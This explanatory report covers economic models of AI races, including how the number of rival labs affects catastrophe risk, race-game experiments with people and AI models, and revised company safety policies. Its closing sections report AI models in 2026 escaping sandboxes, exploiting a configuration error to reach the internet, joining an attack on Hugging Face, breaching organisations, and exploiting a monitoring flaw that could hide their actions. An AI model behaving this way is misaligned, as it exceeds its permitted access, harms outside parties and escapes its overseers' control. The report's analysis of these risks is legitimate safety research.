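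If a researcher who changes companies brings a method that spares the new employer a failed experiment, the move saves real resources as well as transferring income. A large experiment can cost 100 million yuan in computing power, so avoiding one would cover five years of the researcher's pay at 20 million yuan a year. But a company that expects its methods to leave with its staff has less reason to pay for the experiments that produce them.

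The effect on risk is harder to predict. Shared recipes narrow the gap between laboratories, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrower gap between the top two teams increases the risk when teams know each other's capabilities. A new laboratory may also hire people away from the leader and slow it down. Safety methods can spread too, though a company under pressure may be quicker to copy methods that make its models more capable.

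### Telling excess from shortage

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Meta's offers cheap compared with the value that companies create. He could be right even about the largest packages. If an improvement to ChatGPT were worth 10 cents a year to each of a billion users, it would be worth $100 million a year. When users receive most of that value, pay may understate a researcher's contribution, and there may be too few researchers. But if a rival would have made the same improvement three months later, hiring the researcher gave users only three extra months of it, worth $25 million. Mann's argument also addresses only whether the hiring is wasteful, and an improvement that users value may still bring dangerous capabilities closer.

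High pay can also draw more people into training, which reduces the number AI takes from other work. Among departments surveyed by the Computing Research Association, international applications to doctoral programmes in computing rose by 88 percent between 2022 and 2025, and domestic applications rose by 44 percent. One person can apply to several universities, so these figures don't measure the number of applicants. The number of places may limit training more than the number of applicants does. Newly admitted doctoral students in computer science fell in number by 15 percent in 2025, according to the association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Most people who received doctorates in 2024 had started before ChatGPT appeared, so the latest pay can't explain the recent growth in graduates.

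High pay at the top is consistent with both a shortage and an excess of researchers. Tracking everyone who trains for frontier research, including those who never get a job in it, would be more informative. In Frank and Cook's argument, people keep entering until the average entrant does no better than in another career. If the whole group earned far more than similar people elsewhere, something other than poor prospects would be limiting entry, such as a lack of university places or computing power. If most of them ended up worse off than people in other fields, overcrowding would be more likely.

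Earnings still don't measure value to society. To measure that, researchers would need to know how long rivals take to make the same discoveries independently, and whether the industry as a whole slows down when a leading researcher leaves. Short delays and no slowdown would point to excess. They would also need to compare people who moved into AI from another science with similar people who narrowly missed the chance. If the other science lost work that nobody replaced, and AI would have progressed almost as fast without the newcomers, then AI was attracting too many people from that science.

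## Models of 2026 that vary the number of AI contenders

Recent economic models differ on whether an extra contender makes an AI race more dangerous. An extra contender increases the danger in a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn and in one by Gan. In an earlier model by Polborn alone, every contender after the second makes the race safer. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci study only two firms and find that competition can make them release a product too early or too late. All of these results concern danger more than waste.

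### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fragmentation divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms, which then put more of it into speed and less into avoiding an existential catastrophe ("doom"). AGI arrives sooner, and the chance of doom once somebody reaches AGI (the conditional risk) is higher.

They also find a critical market size below which firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that size, firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

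A small example with invented equations and numbers produces the same pattern. If the firms spent everything on speed, they would reach AGI in two years on average. They discount the future at 5 percent a year. A firm's chance of causing doom is half the share of its budget that it spends on speed, so a firm with no safety spending has a 50 percent chance. The first firm to reach AGI safely gains $200 billion and the others get nothing, while doom costs every firm $100 billion.

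| Number of firms | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of budget spent on speed | 28% | 54% | 67% | 73% |
| Expected wait for AGI (years) | 7.2 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Chance of doom once AGI arrives | 14% | 27% | 33% | 36% |
| Each firm's expected gain when AGI arrives | $158 billion | $46 billion | $0 | −$20 billion |

The critical size here is four firms. With eight, the first firm to reach AGI gains $91 billion on average, after allowing for doom, and each of the others loses $36 billion on average. Since each firm has only a one-in-eight chance of winning, all of them would prefer that nobody reached AGI. But no firm can ensure that alone, and winning is still $127 billion better than losing.

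Dziuda says in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that firms "may as well participate" and hope to win, because a firm that quit the race would still suffer if a rival caused doom. The article suggests that this could explain why some heads of AI companies warn publicly about the dangers of AI while investing billions in it.

This also changes the theory of entry, in which firms stop entering once the next one expects no profit. If a firm expects to lose money by staying out, it may enter a race in which it expects to lose less.

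When every firm receives more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on conditional risk changes sign at the critical size. UChicago Harris explains that when there are few firms, extra resources may let them spend more on both safety and capability.

The effect of extra resources changes sign in the example because firms, as in Lee and Wilde's patent race, compare winning now with still being in the race. Extra resources bring the outcome closer, so firms discount it less. With two firms, the expected outcome is good, so being in the race becomes more valuable and each firm is more careful. With eight, the expected outcome is bad, so being in the race becomes worse and winning immediately looks better by comparison. Doubling every firm's resources lowers the risk from 26.8 to 26.0 percent with two firms, leaves it unchanged with four,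 and raises it from 36.3 to 36.6 percent with eight. In this example, the number of firms affects the risk far more than the resources each firm has.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on the race. The players in its model choose when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe hurts all of them whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. The harm partly cancels in the example above too, since a firm loses $100 billion from doom whichever firm causes it. But firms there also choose how much to spend on safety, and that spending changes the chance of doom. If doom cost each firm $400 billion instead, the risk with two firms would fall from 27 to 15 percent. The size of the catastrophe therefore stops mattering only if a contender thinks its own choices hardly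 affect the risk.

### Why two contenders could be the worst number

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two contenders take more risk than three or more do. Players in his model choose how loosely to restrain a new technology. Looser restraints make it more powerful, but beyond some unknown level it causes a catastrophe for everyone.

He compares this to the fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody was certain whether a bomb of a given size would do so, but if one was safe, a second of the same size would be safe too. The risk in the model therefore depends only on the loosest restraints any player chooses. A player with tighter restraints can relax them to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding to the risk, so all players end up equally reckless.

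If there is no catastrophe, a player whose technology has strength *x* wins with a probability proportional to *x*^α, where α measures how decisive a lead is. Each player values winning at *v* and loses 1 in a catastrophe. In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to the looseness of the restraints. In the safest equilibrium with *N* players, the probability of a catastrophe is

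1 / (1 + *N*²(1 + *v*/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)α*v*))

provided that this is below the risk of having no restraints. Polborn uses a prize worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, for which the formula gives these risks.

| Number of players | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead matters moderately (α = 3) | 6.7% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| A lead is nearly decisive (α = 30) | 42% | 39% | 32% | 24% |

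The risk falls because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat seven rivals than one. The harm a player would suffer in a catastrophe doesn't shrink in the same way, since a player's own death is equally bad for it however many others die. Extra players do reduce each player's expected prize, so each has less to lose, but this effect is weaker when the prize is small.

A single developer would be safer than any group of competitors. If a lead is decisive enough, competitors drop all restraints, even when the prize is trivial compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

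The benefit of having more players also depends on how much each one values winning, because the player that values it most determines how reckless everyone is. If a third player valued the prize twice as highly as the first two, the risk in the top row would rise from 6.7 to 11.1 percent instead of falling to 6.1 percent.

There is always another equilibrium in which no contender shows restraint, because restraint by one achieves nothing if the others show none. Polborn's result about the number of contenders applies to the safest equilibrium, which he treats as a natural one for them to coordinate on. That equilibrium is a less natural choice if contenders distrust one another, and a larger group may find it harder to coordinate.

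### The price of a month's delay

In Polborn's model, players weigh a better chance of winning against a greater risk of catastrophe. Gan uses a similar comparison to define the "hurdle", the reduction in danger that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay.

The labs' computing power doubles every six months. Each lab uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. A lab that does more capability research reaches the final level of AI sooner, which leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

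If all labs survive, each has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. A lab that arrives at date *T* wins with a probability proportional to e^(−κ*T*), where κ measures how much arriving early matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other then has a 55 percent chance of winning.

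The derivation starts with *N* labs moving at the same pace. The *value of a month* is the danger the industry would avoid if every lab took one month longer. Gan measures danger as hazard added up over time, so a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year comes to 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Each lab produces 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so if one lab alone arrives a month earlier, it adds danger equal to the value of a month divided by *N*.

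The lab gains in two ways from arriving earlier. It receives its money a month sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate, *r*. Its chance of winning also rises by about κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying this increase by the prize, Π, and dividing by the lab's current expected payoff, Π/*N* + *B*, gives a proportional gain of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's value.

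The lab stops speeding up when the added hazard equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hurdle:

value of a month = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

A common rule would move all the labs together, so their chances of winning would stay the same. A rule that maximised their joint payoff would also include all the hazard to them, so its hurdle would be only *r*.

Two forces explain the difference. The hazard externality adds (*N* − 1)*r* because each lab ignores the hazard that its speed creates for the others. Business stealing adds κ(*N* − 1)π because a lab that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of winning. With three labs, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month, of which discounting accounts for 0.25 points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and business stealing for 7.5. A racing lab therefore requires 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as a common rule would.

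In Mankiw and Whinston's theorem, business stealing can cause waste because it leads too many firms to pay the cost of entry. Gan's model fixes the number of labs, and the same incentive can create danger by making them hurry.

### From two labs to five

Gan calculated the outcome for different numbers of labs, keeping each lab's computing power the same as others joined.

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
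|---|---|---|
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 49% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 81% |

The 75 percent for three racing labs and the 18 months their race takes are inputs. Gan took them from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan also assumed that the labs in that scenario used half their computing power for capability research, and chose κ so that three labs in the model would do the same.

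In this model, adding a third lab raises the risk by 22 points, and a fourth raises it by another 6. A fifth adds nothing because, with four labs, each already uses all its computing power except the 5 percent for safety. Making the contest half as decisive reduces the risk slightly more than removing the third lab.

The common rule would almost stop capability research and lengthen the period from 18 months to 69. Labs would still reach the end because their computing power keeps growing. This prescription is extreme, which is a reason to trust the direction of Gan's results more than their size.

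Gan also tried a starting risk of 25 percent. The common rule lowers that risk to 3.8 percent, and a racing lab's hurdle is 6.9 times the common rule's, instead of 33. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates don't assume full-speed development. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes three labs choose the assumed pace, because one more month of delay would avoid so little danger that discounting and the hazard externality alone would make them go faster than that.

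### How much of the danger comes from business stealing

Unlike the hurdle, the probability of catastrophe doesn't divide neatly into parts. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk with three labs would fall from 75 to 12 percent. This is 91 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve, so business stealing seems to explain nearly all of the excess risk.

The answer changes if one first removes the hazard externality, so that each lab counts all the hazard from its own research but still competes for the prize. The risk then falls to 33 percent. Removing business stealing next lowers it to 6 percent, and this second drop is only 39 percent of the total reduction.

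Gan explains that the two forces, business stealing and the hazard externality, multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates will accept three times as much hazard for any private gain, including a better chance of winning. Averaged over both orders, business stealing accounts for 65 percent of the reduction. With a starting risk of 25 percent, business stealing's average share is 44 percent, so the hazard externality matters slightly more.

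Labs in the model also speed up when safety becomes easier. If each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge and labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because labs speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster pace cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain.

### When each lab brings its own hazard

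In Gan's main calculations, extra labs add hazard only by making everyone race faster, but a new lab may also bring a new chance of an accident. Gan therefore also considers a version in which each lab creates a third of the original three-lab hazard, however many labs there are. The hurdle becomes

value of a month = 3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π

Each lab now counts a third of its own hazard however many labs are racing, so that part of the hurdle stays constant. The business-stealing part depends on two opposing effects. A lab with more rivals has more business to take, but each added rival also brings a business of its own, which makes the prize a smaller share of the industry's value.

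With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Each lab races hardest when there are three. Going from three labs to five slows each one down but adds two more that could cause a catastrophe. Each of five labs moves at the same pace as each of two, but together the five create two and a half times as much hazard.

Total risk rose with each added lab in the cases Gan computed, which covered one to five labs. Gan presents this as a numerical result, not a general theorem, because a large enough reduction in each lab's pace could outweigh the extra sources of accidents.

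### Publishing every finding at once

If every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable, which Gan calls the ideal form of open source, labs slow down to the pace they would keep under a common rule. They all work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead and business stealing disappears.

Publishing also removes the hazard externality. When labs keep their findings private, a lab that does more research gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only 1/*N* of the hazard it adds. When labs publish, one lab's extra research brings every lab's arrival forward, but by only 1/*N* as much as if all labs had done the same. The lab then weighs 1/*N* of the timing benefit against 1/*N* of the hazard, the same proportion as under a common rule.

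Real publication falls short of this. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps its lead during the delay, and one that holds back its best findings still has a reason to race. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read whatever is published. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, so the result doesn't cover the risk of deliberate misuse of what the labs publish.

Publishing findings about capability also differs from disclosing how much computing power a lab devotes to safety. That disclosure would let outsiders check the lab's safety effort, but wouldn't stop the lab from getting ahead.

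### When being first is worth the risk

In the model by Choi and colleagues, each of two firms can release its product now, or test it privately and decide later. A firm can therefore wait for its rival to test the danger first, which the racing labs in Gan's model never do. If one firm releases first and the other follows, the first keeps more than half the market.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe product earns $100 million a year, while an unsafe one costs its maker $450 million before it is withdrawn. Each product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases alone in the first year therefore expects to lose $10 million. If both firms release, they share the market and its risks equally, and each expects to lose $5 million. Tests take a year and reveal every fault, so the two firms would have the highest combined earnings if both waited.

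But a firm that releases early has an advantage in the second year if both products turn out to be safe. The probability that both are safe is 72 percent if their safety is moderately correlated. The size of the advantage determines what the firms do.

| Early firm's share of the later market | 55% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from releasing early | $3.6 million | $7.2 million | $14.4 million |
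| Result | Both wait | Both wait or both release | Both release |

With a 70 percent share, the gain from releasing early exceeds the $10 million loss, so each firm releases early whatever it expects the other to do, creating a race to the bottom.

With a 60 percent share, releasing is worthwhile for a firm only if its rival also releases, because the firm then bears only half the first-year loss and avoids being second. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. Both firms would be better off waiting, and they would wait if each trusted the other to do the same. A false rumour that a rival was about to release could start such a race.

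### When each firm waits for the other

The opposite problem arises when tests are unreliable and the two products are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. Each firm can then learn whether its own product is safe from the other's release. Suppose the chance of a fault is 25 percent, tests find only three-quarters of faults, and the early firm keeps 60 percent of the later market. The other numbers stay the same. The firms can expect these profits over the two years.

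| | Each early firm | Each waiting firm | Both firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release early | $18.8 million | – | $37.5 million |
| One releases early | $7.5 million | $30 million | $37.5 million |
| Both wait | – | $12.9 million | $25.8 million |

The two firms would earn $11.7 million more in total if at least one released early, because the release would reveal a fault that tests might miss. But each prefers to let the other take the risk, so neither releases early, which is the insufficient entry that Choi and colleagues describe.

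A firm can also have a reason to wait when its rival's product reveals nothing about its own. If the rival releases early, fails and leaves the market, the firm that waited can have all the customers.

Choi and colleagues find that the type of distortion depends on the chance that a product is unsafe. For a given first-mover advantage, moderate risks can produce a race to the bottom, and higher risks can produce insufficient entry. If the risk is higher still, neither firm releases early, which also maximizes their joint profit. In the main calculations, where an unsafe product costs a firm as much as a safe one earns in a period, neither firm releases early when the risk exceeds 73 percent. A larger first-mover advantage can turn insufficient entry into a race to the bottom, but only at the lower risks.

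Insufficient entry hurts the firms, but not necessarily the public. In the example above, suppose that a safe product is worth as much to its buyers as to its maker. Early release then benefits society only if an unsafe product does less than about $1.07 billion of total harm. Above that, the firms' reluctance to go first protects the public. Choi and colleagues conclude that, when a catastrophe would be very harmful and the two periods matter about equally, society does best if neither firm releases early.

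In the model, even one rival can make a firm more or less willing to wait, depending on how much the firm could learn by waiting and how much of the market it would lose. The model can't show what a third or a tenth rival would change.

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh also study two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but let them keep choosing how fast to advance as the safe level of capability rises. According to Gan, they find that firms can race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high. Greater danger can therefore restrain competitors, as in the model of Choi and colleagues. Firms also find it harder to maintain a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

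### The assumptions that decide the answer

Whether another contender adds danger depends partly on whether it brings new resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the contenders, which fits a company that splits in two or a new laboratory that hires its rivals' researchers and rents chips those rivals would have used. Gan gives every newcomer its own computing power, which fits a company with new investors and data centres.

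In the earlier example with a fixed pool, going from two firms to eight shortens the expected wait for AGI from 45 months to 33. If each of the eight had as many resources as each of the original two, the wait would be 8 months. The conditional risk would hardly differ, at 36.7 percent instead of 36.3. In that example, new resources affect how soon the danger arrives much more than how careful firms are. But the example leaves out the safety knowledge that builds up over time in Gan's model. Including it would make the shorter wait more harmful.

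The models also differ on whether contenders face **the same risk or separate ones**. Polborn's result depends heavily on his assumption that all technologies become dangerous at the same unknown level, so a second contender with the same restraints adds nothing to the risk. If accidents were independent and each contender stayed as careful as in his example, two contenders with a 6.7 percent risk each would have a combined risk of 13 percent, and eight with a 3.1 percent risk each would have a combined risk of 22 percent. The greater care each takes in the larger group would no longer make up for the added contenders. Real accidents probably fall between these cases, since laboratories share training methods but make their own mistakes in security and testing.

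Finally, the answer depends on **who bears the harm**. In Polborn's model, extra contenders are guaranteed to reduce recklessness only if winning is worth no more than avoiding a catastrophe. He considers this a mild assumption, since almost nobody would accept an even chance of death for any prize. It is a stronger assumption for a company's shareholders, who can lose only what they invested but may expect to gain many times as much. If the prize were worth four times the loss and a lead mattered moderately, a third contender would raise the risk from 50 to 53 percent. Polborn's conclusion is therefore more plausible if AI company leaders act as though their own lives were at stake than if they think mainly about the value of their shares.

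## Evidence on whether rivals make developers less careful, 2025–2026

Gan and Polborn disagree about whether a third contender adds to the danger, and neither tested this on real decisions. Since then, researchers have had people and AI models play a simplified AI race, and developers have rewritten safety policies, paused work and disclosed accidents. All of this evidence concerns danger rather than waste. People and companies seem to react to what their rivals do, but it is much harder to tell whether the number of rivals matters.

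### People in a two-company race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which people recruited online played in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In each round, a player moved one step by choosing "safe" or one and a half by choosing "unsafe". The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

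Unsafe moves also earned more straight away. Each player received 2 points for the round when both were unsafe, and 1 point when both were safe. But at the end, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A winner who had always been unsafe faced the maximum risk, one who had been unsafe half the time faced half of it, and losers faced none. The researchers set the maximum at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different pairs and analysed the choices of 338 people.

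The table shows how often people chose unsafe after the first round and what the rules imply for a race of nine rounds, which is the expected length.

| Maximum risk of a setback | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of unsafe choices | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Expected points for each player if both are always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Points for each player if both are always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |

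When the maximum risk was 10 percent, two reckless players could expect to do slightly better than two careful ones. At 60 and 90 percent, two reckless players could expect to do much worse, yet people still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They added the 10 percent version later, and people took more risks in it.

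This response to danger is much weaker than theory predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse*, the related study with AI players, includes a model in which players copy successful strategies. In that model, unsafe play falls from 98 percent to 2 percent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. People may have stayed reckless partly because a player needs only one more unsafe move than the rival to win. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize and carries a 10 percent risk of a setback even in the most dangerous version.

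The rival's previous move seemed to matter more. If a player would choose the unsafe option 50 percent of the time after the rival played safe, the main estimate implies about 70 percent after the rival played unsafe. But a second analysis, which allowed each pair its own general tendency to take risks, found a smaller effect. For a player who had just played safe, the rise was only from 50 to 57 percent, which could be due to chance.

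The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind raised the chance of an unsafe choice from 50 to about 57 percent. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded players' first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead taking slightly more risk. Because unsafe moves themselves put players ahead, cause and effect are hard to separate.

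The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against treating them as proof of causation. The stakes were also small and no one else was harmed, which limits the comparison with AI companies. Every player had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to two or five rivals.

### AI models in races with up to five companies

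*Humans Are More Diverse* used the same game in two-player races. The AI models in those races differed far more from one another than the human groups in the table did. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for people.

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using two small OpenAI models, each playing against copies of itself. They ran 30 races for each model at each group size. The last row of the table follows from the rules of the game.

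| Number of players | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| Points per round for each player if all are safe | 0.33 | 0 | −0.2 |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the group grew. GPT-5.4-nano was already so reckless with three players that it had little room to become more so. In separate two-player races, it chose the unsafe option only about 55 percent of the time, which could mean the step from one rival to two matters most. But the researchers didn't run two-player races that matched the larger ones, so differences in setup could also explain the gap.

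Adding players to the experiment also changed the payoffs. In every round, the players divide 4 points among themselves and each safe player gives up 1 point for its precautions, so two safe players earn 1 point each, while five lose points. A new competitor may well reduce profits in a real market too, but the experiment can't separate the effect of lower profits from the effect of having another rival to beat. The instructions also grew longer with each added player.

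Small changes in wording mattered much more than group size. The researchers could add a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This sentence also changed the effect of falling behind. Without it, GPT-5-nano made the unsafe choice 33 percent of the time when last and 20 percent when leading. With the bolder descriptions, it took more risks when leading than when last.

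It is also unclear how well AI players understand the game. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. An unsafe choice by such a player may be a mistake rather than a response to competition.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies have stated more plainly how rivals affect them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic originally said that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

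Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

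Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

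These terms do not cover a careless competitor that is close behind, which is the case that matters most for a race to the bottom. They also resemble the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which capabilities are public and a leader takes more precautions when it is further ahead.

The number of competitors affects both promises. If each competitor independently had an 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument (an invented figure), all of them could do so 64 percent of the time with two competitors, but only 33 percent of the time with five. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one is close behind. A third commitment works in the opposite direction, because a larger industry offers more safeguards to copy. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious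 effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay anything.

The new policy shows what Anthropic expects to do under pressure, but it does not show that Anthropic has already become less careful. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals continued, had not yet arisen. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, and that statement remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

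Competition may not fully explain why Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also said that specific lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid, a problem that a developer without rivals could have had. A company also has an interest in blaming its rivals for a change that suits its own business. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought it was oversimplified but not wrong to attribute the change to competitive pressure. He reported that many outsiders saw the change as a broken commitment, and asked why other companies would promise what Anthropic could not. If they also retreat, Anthropic's change will have weakened their commitments as well as its own, much as an unsafe move by one player seemed to encourage the other.

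In April 2025, OpenAI had added a narrower clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for its most dangerous models. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

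Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. A single careless rival is enough to trigger it, so it is more likely to apply when there are more rivals. But OpenAI does not have to use the clause, and if it keeps to the clause's conditions, it cannot simply copy the least careful company.

### Companies that stopped anyway

If developers cared only about keeping up, none of the leaders would pause alone. In the second half of 2026, two of them did.

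Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

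OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Also in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

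Anthropic took a longer break in November, pausing the general release of new frontier models and postponing the early training of its next one by six weeks, to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also said it would wait 14 days before using any newly trained AI for research on future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" and said the postponement was not a response to a particular safety problem. The company would extend the postponement if progress on safety was unsatisfactory, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

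Six weeks is a meaningful delay in this industry. In June 2026, the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic were only about a week of progress apart on Epoch AI's capability index. A company that cared only about its rank would be reluctant to accept such a delay unless it had a larger lead in unreleased models.

The pauses are still weak evidence that competition does no harm. OpenAI paused after embarrassing failures, and a company whose models break out of their test environments has other reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and attention from regulators. Askell and colleagues had suggested that such incentives might check a race to the bottom. The pauses were also brief, and nobody knows how long they would have lasted without rivals.

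The companies may also have influenced each other. Anthropic's November delay came after both companies had paused some work and after Amodei had publicly called for a slower pace. If each company is more willing to stop when the other has stopped, rivals can make each other more cautious as well as more hasty.

Anthropic's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have thought that avoiding an accident was worth more than six weeks of progress. They may also have expected rivals to slow down, or have been reacting to something else.

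Amodei also argues that a careful company in the lead can make the others more careful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own racing also makes others race, and that it could set the same example from second place. A new contender with high standards might lead its rivals to improve their safeguards but also leave them less time to do so.

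### Accidents at several developers

Between July and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all reported that models under test had done things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. According to Tahiti Infos, some of these models got onto the internet and broke into websites, without serious consequences so far.

The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three organisations during tests with faulty settings, Anadolu Agency reported.

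Four developers reported similar accidents within five months, which would be unlikely if such accidents were rare and independent. Either these accidents are common at every company, or the companies share a cause, so the reports do not confirm that each contender is a separate source of danger. The companies' models reached similar levels of ability at about the same time, and the companies test them in similar ways. Companies also had more reason to search their records after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

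A shared contractor could be another common cause, because one mistake by a firm that sets up tests for several developers can let all their models out. If all break-ins came from such mistakes, the chance of at least one break-in would not grow with the number of developers that used the firm.

For accidents that each do limited damage, the total number matters, so extra developers add to the harm even when their failures share a cause. Four developers that fail together cause four break-ins instead of one. For a catastrophe that needs to happen only once, the chance of at least one failure matters more than the total.

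The number of companies may also be a poor measure of exposure to accidents. One company that runs a thousand tests with powerful agents could cause more accidents than ten companies that run a few tests each. Dividing the same tests among more companies would then add little danger, unless the smaller companies were worse at containing their models. The known accidents may be only part of the total. METR and Redwood Research, a research group that works on controlling AI systems, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

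In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers' safeguards, training methods and willingness to hold a model back determine the risk of disaster, which is therefore not fixed. If so, the accidents of 2026 give no stable figure for the risk that each company adds, since every company has changed its precautions in response to them. The accidents also don't show whether competition was to blame, since a developer with no rivals could have misconfigured the same tests, though it might have spent more time checking them.

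### One rival or one more rival

Most of this evidence compares a careful rival with a careless one, or a distant rival with a close one, rather than an industry of four contenders with an industry of five. Gan's and Polborn's models differ only about contenders after the second, so evidence that developers watch their rivals fits both.

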